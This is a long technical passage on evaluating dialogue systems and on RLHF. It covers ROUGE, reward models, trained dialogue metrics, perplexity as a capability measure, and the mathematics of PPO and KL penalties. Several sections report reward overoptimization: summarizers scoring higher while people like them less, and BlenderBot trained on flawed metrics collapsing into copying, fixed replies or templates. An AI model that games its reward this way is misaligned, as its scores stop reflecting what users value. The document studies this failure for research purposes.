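of pairs. Over 10,000 posts, so small a lead is still unlikely to be a coincidence, and the researchers would find the better system. At 50% agreement, ROUGE would favor each system equally often and no number of posts would help. A crude metric can therefore be useful while systems are poor and lose all its value as they improve, which is the situation that the bottleneck argument describes.

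The human-written reference summaries are probably part of the problem with ROUGE. ROUGE measures how closely a summary matches the author's, but labelers usually preferred the summaries from the model trained on human feedback. A summary must differ from the reference to improve on it, and most differences lower its ROUGE score. On a well-known set of news articles, labelers even preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary.

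Some of the drop may also occur because two summaries from the same good model are close in quality, which makes them harder for any judge to rank. But this cannot explain why the reward model did so much better than ROUGE on the feedback model's summaries. The reward model had an advantage there because it had learned from labelers' choices on the same kind of post. On news articles, where it had no such training, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model still agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the labelers agreed with one another (66.9%).

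### Pushing a metric too far

Stiennon and colleagues then used the metrics to improve summaries directly. For each post, they drew multiple summaries from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more summaries optimized the metric more strongly. With ROUGE, quality peaked after fewer draws and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models. Only the score used for choosing differed, so this is the most direct evidence in their study that a poor metric limits a system.

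The reward models in "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also had limits. The paper reports a separate experiment in which several summarizers were trained by reinforcement learning on an earlier version of the reward model, with different limits on how far each could move from the supervised model. Labelers liked the summaries better after light training, but with heavier training their opinion fell while the predicted quality kept rising. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. This is called overoptimization, and it can happen with any imperfect score, including ROUGE.

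One of the reward model's weaknesses was a bias toward long summaries, which showed up in a smaller test. Labelers made minimal edits that improved a summary, and the researchers checked whether the reward model preferred the new version. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people (84.1%). When the edit shortened the summary, the reward model's rate fell to 62.6%, compared with 76.4% for people. This bias may be one reason the feedback models wrote longer summaries.

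### From summaries to conversation

Stiennon and colleagues name dialogue among the tasks that could use their method. Word overlap with a reference should be an even worse measure of quality in dialogue than in summarization. Good summaries of a post should share some words because they draw on the same text, but two good replies to the same message may share none. Overlap could therefore be uninformative in dialogue even before models improve.

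A learned reward might not work as well for dialogue as it does for summarization. A labeler can check every statement in a 48-token summary against the original post. But to judge a reply such as "there may be snow at the top", the labeler would have to know whether Scottish mountains have snow in May. The quality of a question may also depend on what the user says next, which labelers don't see when they compare single replies.

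Summaries also have a clearer purpose than dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it would convey the post to someone who could not read it. They separately rated coverage, accuracy and coherence, which all contribute to this aim, and the models trained on human feedback improved on all three. In dialogue, humanness, engagingness and groundedness can conflict, so a single reward has to combine them in some way. Stiennon and colleagues warn that researchers' own judgments are probably not the right standard where people disagree about what a model should do.

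### Metrics that learn

Dialogue researchers had already started to train evaluators. ADEM (2017) scores a candidate reply using the conversation and a reference reply. It learns from human ratings of replies, so it closely resembles a reward model, except that it needs a reference. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) point out that references and ratings are expensive and that researchers would have to collect them again for every new kind of conversation.

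Later metrics gradually removed the need for reference replies and human ratings. USR, from 2020, uses neither. One part of it hides words in the reply and measures how well a language model can predict them. Another estimates whether the reply belongs to the conversation, and USR combines the two into one score. That score has a correlation of about 0.4 with human judgment. MAUDE, from the same year, also works without a reference, so it can score live conversations, which have none. A simpler option is to score each reply by its likelihood under a dialogue model.

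USR's word-prediction part and the language-model score both measure likelihood. They can score any reply without a human reference, but they still give higher scores to predictable replies. A phrase such as "I don't know" should therefore score well, and so should a reply that repeats the user's words.

Metrics that learn from human ratings can be fragile too. Deriu and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which removing the punctuation from a reply raised its ADEM score 64% of the time. Human raters would probably not see this as an improvement. The quality a metric measures also matters. Ghazarian and colleagues show two chatbots whose replies are all relevant to what the user said, though only one is interesting to talk to. A metric that learned to recognize relevance would rate the two about equally.

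### Trained metrics as rewards

A correlation of 0.4 is measured on replies from ordinary systems. Reinforcement learning makes a system search for new replies with higher scores, and the correlation may not hold for those. Deriu and colleagues tested this by training BlenderBot for 15 rounds of 500 updates with a trained metric as the only reward. They did this with six metrics on each of three sets of conversations: everyday small talk, talk about emotional experiences, and strangers getting to know each other in assigned roles. They ran each experiment ten times and analyzed the run with the highest score.

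Using the metrics as rewards did not improve BlenderBot's replies, which shows that the metrics were unsound. The model fell into one of three patterns: copying parts of the conversation, giving the same reply to everything, or filling a fixed template with words from the conversation. With MAUDE as the reward on small talk, it answered every message with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?"

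The table gives the scores for the conversations between strangers. The "Full copy" column is for replies that only repeat the conversation so far. Deriu and colleagues tested these separately after seeing how often the trained systems copied. Each metric has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row. ATT is a metric trained to distinguish human replies from machine-written ones.

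| Metric | People | BlenderBot before training | Full copy | After training on the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, word prediction | 0.267 | 0.185 | 0.794 | 0.852 |
| USR, fit with conversation | 0.927 | 0.847 | 0.925 | 0.977 |
| USR, combined | 7.512 | 6.797 | 8.933 | 7.542 |
| ATT | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.813 |
| MAUDE | 0.951 | 0.844 | 0.898 | 0.933 |
| Language-model likelihood | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.223 | 0.250 |

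Before training, all six metrics correctly scored human replies above BlenderBot's. After training, the degenerate replies outscored the human ones on five of the six. Across the three sets of conversations, degenerate replies outscored human ones in 15 of 18 cases, and replies that copied the conversation did so in 12. ATT gave a score of 0.813 to a string of exclamation marks, numbers and swear words.

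The two likelihood-based metrics were especially vulnerable to copying. Replies that repeated the user's words scored higher than human replies on all three sets of conversations. Such replies are easy to predict, as the earlier experiments with contradictions also suggested. The fixed replies that these metrics favored are mostly fluent. For the emotional conversations, the reply with the best language-model score began "I'm so sorry to hear that" and asked what had happened. That would be a decent answer to many sad stories, but a bad one to someone who has just got engaged or has already received it in the same conversation.

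Deriu and colleagues set out to break the metrics, so these results are close to a worst case. They picked the highest-scoring run out of ten, and the algorithm they describe has no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. A metric that fails this test may still be good enough to choose between two ordinary chatbots, as the first two columns of the table suggest. But the experiment shows that a respectable correlation with human ratings is not enough to make a metric suitable as a reward. Reward models could fail in the same way, since they are trained evaluators too. Human labels can train a reward model to penalize copying, but only if labelers see enough copied replies and mark them down.

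### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Perplexity became a focus of attention again in late 2026, this time as a measure of AI models' capability. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. In his view, the other methods in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data.

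Pachocki describes the predictor as a compressor, and the two are mathematically equivalent. An efficient code needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store a token with probability $p$, so a model that gives the actual tokens higher probabilities can store the same text in fewer bits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The last two figures correspond to 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token.

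Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured 13 base models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase, not on conversation. The models had not seen this data in training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) is fascinated by how well this measure of next-token prediction still matches the performance people perceive in real use.

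However, perplexity does not always reflect large improvements in a model. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that period, and almost all of the progress must have come from training after pretraining, including the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

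Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that because each company uses its own data, readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

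The news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. The contrast is larger among OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. The differences come from later training, mainly the reinforcement learning that taught o1 and o3 to reason.

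Kaplan's other two objections concern the use of perplexity as a limit on AI development. As oaoage reports them, developers could change the number by adjusting their training or the test format, and a cap on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Metrics commonly have these problems once people have a reason to base decisions on them.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress is not reflected in perplexity. Among downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed base-model perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar for perplexity on code, web text and other pretraining data. By this estimate, about half of the progress is not reflected in perplexity, although Ivanov is unsure whether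 the figure applies to the leading companies' unreleased models.

### Predicting text and replying well

The finding that perplexity tracks capability is compatible with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that log-probability agrees with raters no better than chance, because the two compared different things. OpenAI compared models by how well they predicted the same text, while Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries by the probability one model assigned them. A model can predict text very well even if the texts it rates most probable are not the ones people like best.

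A variation on the *Guernica* example shows how a model's predictions can improve while its replies do not. Suppose that all the "Dalí" answers come from one careless forum. A model that cannot recognize the forum's style gives "Dalí" a probability of 15% everywhere and has a perplexity of 2.55. A better model recognizes the style, predicts "Dalí" there and gives only correct answers elsewhere. Its perplexity is much lower, at 1.67, but it still answers "Dalí" 15% of the time over the whole dataset. A user who writes like the forum's members will always get the wrong answer.

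The model with lower perplexity does have an advantage in later training. It has learned to distinguish careful answers from careless ones, so a modest number of human judgments might be enough to teach it to answer carefully every time. The weaker model mixes correct and wrong answers in every context. Lower perplexity can therefore make it easier to train a model to give good replies, even when the model does not yet give them.

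This limits the claim that likelihood-based metrics hold back dialogue. Perplexity is useful for comparing base models on the same text with the same tokens, and it makes sense that raters preferred the versions of Meena with lower perplexity, since all of them had learned only to predict the next token. It is a poor guide for choosing between fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Preference training deliberately moves a model away from the human distribution, so a team that chose by perplexity would often undo the improvement. The index in the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic also measures capability, not conversation quality, so it doesn't show whether people enjoyed talking to o3 more than to GPT-4.5.

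## The RLHF objective

In RLHF, the reward model's scores and the strength of the KL penalty determine which replies a dialogue model favors and how far it moves from its starting point. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) introduced the basic method for language models.

### Collecting comparisons

Developers start with a set of prompts, which in dialogue are conversations that end with a user's message. A model writes several replies to each prompt, and a labeler picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues used four replies because a labeler who has read the prompt can judge more replies with little extra effort. They asked labelers to pick a reply instead of scoring each one because people in their early experiments struggled to give consistent numerical scores.

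Labelers can also rank the replies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, they ranked four to nine replies per prompt, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, but these are far from independent. When the developers shuffled the pairs into the dataset separately, the reward model overfitted, so they averaged the loss over all pairs from the same prompt.

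The judgments are noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time on which of four texts was best, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on which text was most positive and 46% on summaries. Even so, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model to continue stories in a given style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

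### Fitting the reward model

Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model. They replace the last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for reply $y$ in context $x$. To connect rewards with choices, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

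$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $y_w$ is the reply that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to "Good luck! Which route are you taking?" and 0.2 to "Good luck!" The gap of 1 implies that 73% of people would prefer the question. Training widens the gap a little if the labeler prefers the question, where the loss is 0.31, and narrows it by more if the labeler prefers the plain reply, where the loss is 1.31. If 90% of labelers prefer the question, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, the natural logarithm of the 9-to-1 odds.

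The reward model is still trained by maximum likelihood, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It learns to predict which reply people choose, rather than what they write as a language model would.

Only the differences between rewards for replies to the same prompt matter. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to a prompt does not change the predicted choices, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it does not change the best policy either. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose one reply over the other, which can differ from how strongly they prefer it. If nearly everyone slightly prefers a reply with a correctly placed comma, the comma can raise the reward as much as a correct date does.

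### The policy gradient

Developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the model's parameters, because a reply consists of discrete tokens. They use the policy gradient instead. The policy $\pi_\theta$, which is the dialogue model with parameters $\theta$, writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training changes the probability of each reply according to its score:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

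Here $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of the policy's replies to the prompt. The update raises the probability of replies that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of those below it.

A policy that has copied the *Guernica* data answers "Dalí" 15% of the time and gives a true answer the rest of the time. If true answers get a reward of 1 and false ones 0, the average reward is 0.85. With this average as the baseline, each sampled true answer has a weight of +0.15 and each "Dalí" a weight of −0.85. A sampled "Dalí" therefore has a much stronger effect than a sampled "Picasso", but it occurs less often.

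The baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average. Without it, a true answer would have a weight of 1 and "Dalí" a weight of 0, so the probability of "Dalí" would fall only because the probabilities of true answers rose. A small batch that happened to contain only "It was Picasso" would then strongly raise the probability of that wording, even though other true answers have the same weight.

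### Proximal policy optimization

Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), as did InstructGPT. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains the two things PPO adds to the basic policy gradient.

A value model estimates the reward to expect from an unfinished reply, which provides a separate baseline at each token. A token's advantage is the estimated outcome after choosing it minus this baseline. If the expected reward drops when the policy writes "Dalí", the update can penalize mainly that token rather than the whole sentence.

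The other is a limit on each update. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the reply. For a token with advantage $A$, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is nothing to gain from raising the probability of a good token from 0.10 to more than 0.12 before the policy writes new replies. This lets developers use the same batch for several small updates without letting a few lucky samples change the policy too much.

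PPO takes a lot of compute because developers have to run four models: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and calculates the baseline from the scores of a group of replies to the same prompt, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*.

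PPO limits how far the policy can move in a single update, but the policy can still drift far over many updates. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a plain version of PPO kept raising the reward while human and GPT-4 judges found no matching improvement, and the policy settled into longer replies with fixed patterns. Of the several constraints they tried, only a penalty on KL divergence or a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out kept training stable for long.

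### The KL penalty

The full objective for a context $x$ is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference model is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. In practice, developers subtract $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled reply. If a reply is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, its reward falls by $2.3\beta$.

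Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work on music and dialogue. They used it to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety. In their style experiments, labelers judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that a better reward model would not remove the need for a KL penalty. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy without a penalty would put all its probability on the replies with the highest reward. If one reply scored slightly above all others, the policy would give only that reply.

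### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by their sum, so that they again add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi^* - r/\beta + \log Z$. After substituting this into the objective, the rewards cancel:

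$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \pi - \log \pi^* + \frac{r}{\beta} - \log Z\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the KL divergence. The divergence is smallest only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses the same identity to recast RLHF as matching a target distribution.

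Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence that a reply is good, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. A smaller $\beta$ makes the same reward count as stronger evidence.

In the *Guernica* example, suppose the reference model copies the data exactly, and the reward is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. With $\beta = 0.5$, each true answer gets a weight of $e^2 = 7.39$ and "Dalí" gets a weight of 1. The weighted sum is $0.85 \times 7.39 + 0.15 = 6.43$, so the probability of "Dalí" falls to $0.15/6.43 = 2.3\%$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the weight of a true answer rises to $e^4 = 54.6$.

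| | Reference model | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Picasso" | 60% | 68.9% | 70.4% |
| "It was Picasso" | 25% | 28.7% | 29.3% |
| "Dalí" | 15% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Expected loss on the human data (nats) | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

The two true answers keep their ratio of 2.4 to 1 because they earn the same reward. The loss on the human data increases as the errors disappear.

The KL penalty is also why the best policy keeps both wordings and a few errors. The next table compares four policies at $\beta = 0.5$.

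| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.850 | 0 | 0.850 |
| Best policy | 0.977 | 0.092 | 0.931 |
| True answers only, in the old ratio | 1 | 0.163 | 0.919 |
| Always "Picasso" | 1 | 0.511 | 0.745 |

Always answering "Picasso" earns the full reward but scores lower on the objective than no training, because it rules out another good wording. Removing the last 2.3% of errors would also increase the KL penalty slightly more than the reward.

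As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with the false answers removed. Dymetman proves this for any reward that is either 0 or 1. Likelihood training on the filtered *Guernica* data has the same ideal result. When someone can label every answer as true or false, filtering and reinforcement learning can therefore have the same target, and any advantage of one over the other must come from how well training reaches that target.

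### Choosing $\beta$

Dymetman shows that the error rate at a given $\beta$ depends heavily on how often the reference model is already right. If 55% of people name Sydney as Australia's capital and the rest answer correctly, the same reward with $\beta = 0.5$ cuts errors to 14%, compared with 2.3% for *Guernica*. With $\beta = 0.25$, the Sydney errors fall to 2.2%.

These results assume the reward is correct. Rafailov and colleagues want a model to know about a misconception that half of people share without repeating it in half of its answers, but a learned reward achieves this only if labelers can spot the misconception. Suppose 55% of labelers prefer "Sydney" because they believe it. The Bradley–Terry gap is then $\log(55/45) = 0.20$ in favor of the wrong answer. The best policy would say "Sydney" 65% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 90% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, so RLHF would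 make the error more common than it was in the human data.

This happens because differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If people prefer one reply to another by 3 to 1, the best policy multiplies the preferred reply's probability relative to the other's by $3^{1/\beta}$, which is 9 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 59,049 for $\beta = 0.1$. With a low enough $\beta$, even a mild majority preference leaves the other reply with almost no probability.

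### Two directions of KL

Likelihood training minimizes the KL divergence from the human data $q$ to the model, $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$. As derived above, RLHF instead minimizes $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which replaces the target $q$ with $\pi^*$ and reverses the direction of the divergence.

The direction of the KL divergence determines whose replies are averaged over. Likelihood training averages over human replies, so it heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people write. RLHF averages over the model's own replies, so it heavily penalizes the model for producing something that has a low probability under the target distribution.

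If a model can match its target exactly, both divergences are zero and the direction makes no difference. It matters for models that cannot. Suppose the target for the Ben Nevis message is 49.95% a question about the route, 49.95% advice about warm clothes, and 0.1% nonsense. A limited model might only be able to settle on one of these compromises:

| | Question | Advice | Nonsense | KL, target to model | KL, model to target |
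|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow model | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.66 | 0.64 |

Likelihood training would favor the broad model, although a fifth of its replies are nonsense. Training in the RLHF direction would favor the narrow model, which almost always asks the same question. The narrow model seems better for a user who wants one sensible reply, but it is worse for someone who asks for ten different ideas.

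Dymetman gives a small example that can be computed exactly, with 27 possible three-token sequences and a reward of 1 for the nine whose first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of each token depends only on the previous token, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. With $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on three sequences that repeat a single token. With $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on just one. The same kind of policy could have come much closer to the ideal spread over all nine, but only by producing more sequences whose first and last tokens differ.

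The direction of KL only partly explains why RLHF reduces variety, and GX-Chen and colleagues argue that people rely on this explanation too much. When $\beta$ is low, even small differences in reward may put most of the target distribution's probability on one reply, so a model that matched the target perfectly would still lack variety. If two replies have equal rewards, lowering $\beta$ never makes the rarer one more common relative to the other. To increase variety, GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by raising the reward of good replies that the reference model seldom gives.

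Korbak and colleagues go further and attribute RLHF's success to matching a target distribution rather than to maximizing reward. Their evidence is that maximizing reward without a KL penalty makes text degenerate, while a method that minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, toward the same kind of target, gets comparable results. This supports their view of the penalty, but the reward still determines the target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward that makes the optimal policy equal to a distribution chosen in advance. If $q$ is the distribution of the human data, the reward $\beta \log(q/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ would make $q$ itself the target of RLHF.

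### What changes in training

Likelihood training compares the model with a human reply one token at a time. RLHF rewards the finished reply, so a different wording gets the same reward if people like it equally well. The more accurate *Guernica* model from earlier gives 70% to "Picasso", 29% to "It was Picasso" and 1% to "Dalí". With $\beta = 0.5$, its RLHF objective is 0.93, compared with 0.85 for the copy. If the third answer had been "Pablo Picasso" instead of "Dalí", the copy would score 1 and the other model 0.94. The RLHF ranking therefore depends on whether the third answer is true, while each model's likelihood loss is the same in both cases.

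More generally, errors count according to how they affect people's choices, provided that labelers notice them.

A single score for a whole reply also does not show where a mistake is. A fifty-token reply with one wrong date just gets a low score. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that such delayed feedback makes reinforcement learning harder and increases the number of samples it needs. The value model in PPO reduces this problem, but only as far as it can judge unfinished replies. Likelihood training, by contrast, has a target for every token.

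The model also learns from its own samples, so it trains in contexts that contain its own earlier words. This addresses the mismatch behind exposure bias. The model gets feedback on mistakes that no human in the data makes, and bad replies provide a direct signal. Supervised fine-tuning, as Chaudhari and colleagues note, normally uses only good examples, so the model learns to imitate them but gets no direct signal about which of its own errors to avoid.

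However, the policy can only learn from replies it produces. If the reference model gives an excellent reply once in a million attempts, 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including it. A human demonstration could teach that reply directly. This is one reason to start with supervised fine-tuning, which makes reasonable replies common enough for reinforcement learning to find and improve.

The reward model also has to stay accurate as the policy's texts change. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the original model's texts with one they kept retraining on the policy's new texts. For summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained with the retrained reward model 71% of the time. Retraining made no clear difference on the simpler style tasks.

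### Supervised training as reinforcement learning

Jiang and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of reinforcement learning. If $y^*$ is the human reply in the data, the supervised update can be written as an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

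The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the sampled reply matches the human one exactly and 0 otherwise. The expression has the form of a policy gradient whose reward is this indicator divided by the probability of the reply.

The division determines what the model learns. Suppose a *Guernica* model received a plain reward of 1 whenever its answer matched that of a randomly chosen person from the data. "Picasso" would receive an average reward of 0.60, "It was Picasso" 0.25 and "Dalí" 0.15. Without a KL penalty, the best policy would always answer "Picasso", as it would under the $-p$ loss.

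Dividing by the model's own probabilities gives all three answers an average reward of exactly 1 when the model copies the data. Because the rewards are equal, training does not change the model. For the more accurate model, the average reward is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for "Picasso", also 0.86 for "It was Picasso", and 0.15/0.01 = 15 for "Dalí". The false answer has the largest supposed reward only because this model gives it less often than people do. A rater's opinion of an answer would not change in this way as the model improved.

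The formula also doesn't show that the two methods find good replies differently. Supervised training takes $y^*$ directly from the data. A policy that gave $y^*$ a probability of one in 10,000 would need about 10,000 samples to produce it once, and that sample would then earn a reward of 10,000. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the variance of this reward grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The two updates are equal on average, but computing the supervised one by sampling would be impractical.

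Zhu and colleagues also show that supervised training maximizes only a lower bound on the plain exact-match reward. In the simplest case, a single human reply with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p$ and the bound is $1 + \log p$. The bound is very close to the expected reward at $p = 0.9$, where it is 0.895, but useless as an estimate at $p = 0.1$, where it is −1.30.

Dynamic fine-tuning removes the division by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. It gives the same updates as the $-p$ loss. Zhu and colleagues tested it in two subjects, with 10,000 training examples and a different 7-billion-parameter model for each.

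| Training method | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7% | 33.4% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 28.8% | 42.0% |

The penalty hardly mattered in mathematics but made a large difference in medicine, where dynamic fine-tuning without it left the model worse than before training. None of these versions used a reward model or sampled from the policy, so ideas from reinforcement learning can improve supervised training without either. However, these tests have known answers, and even a better method of matching known answers gives no credit to an equally good reply that is worded differently.

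### One reply or a whole conversation

The standard objective treats each reply as a separate task. In InstructGPT's training, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the policy received a prompt and wrote a response, the reward model scored the response, and the episode ended. The prompt can contain a long conversation, but nothing that happens after the reply affects its reward.

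Reinforcement learning can also cover several turns. In Zheng and colleagues' general formulation, the conversation so far is the state, the user is the environment, and the policy maximizes the total reward over time. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose a model can reply to a user about to climb Ben Nevis with either general advice, which raters score at 0.7, or the question "Have you walked on snow before?", which they score at 0.5. After the general advice, the next reply can only add details and scores 0.4. After the question, the next reply can give advice that fits the user's experience and scores 0.9. The total is $0.7 + 0.4\gamma$ for the advice and $0.5 + 0.9\gamma$ for the question. Scoring single replies is equivalent to setting $\gamma = 0$, which favors the advice. The question is better whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.4.

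The formula for the best policy extends to this case. Let $u$ be the user's next message, and let $V(x,y,u)$ be the highest value of the objective that the policy can reach from that point on. Then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_u[V(x,y,u)]}{\beta}\right).$$

The objective now rewards a reply for the conversation it makes possible. In 2016, Li, Monroe and colleagues used a handwritten reward with three parts, one of which roughly approximated this by rewarding replies that were easy to answer.

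Estimating what the user will do is difficult. Real users respond slowly, and developers cannot show them thousands of poor replies. A second language model can play the user, but the policy may then learn habits that work only on the simulated user. Feedback is also harder to assign. If a labeler gives one score to a conversation with ten replies of 50 tokens each, that score is the only feedback on 500 token choices. Comparing two conversations is harder than comparing two replies, because the conversations may diverge completely after the first reply.

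Labelers who judge single replies can still recognize the value of a good question. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. In the labeled data, a reply that asked for more information ranked above one that wrongly described the dish as porridge, but the reward model scored the porridge reply higher. The error was in the learned reward rather than in the comparison of single replies. Scoring whole conversations would give the policy an incentive to ask useful questions, but the reward model might still fail to distinguish useful questions from useless ones.

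## Whether reinforcement learning adds anything to supervised training

RLHF fits a reward model to human comparisons by maximum likelihood and then trains the policy on that model's scores. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why this two-stage method should help. The comparisons contain all the human information, and by the data processing inequality, a reward model can lose some of it but cannot add any. The replies that the policy writes during training add none either, because the reward model scores them. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons should therefore work at least as well, yet academic and industry tests have repeatedly favored the two-stage method.

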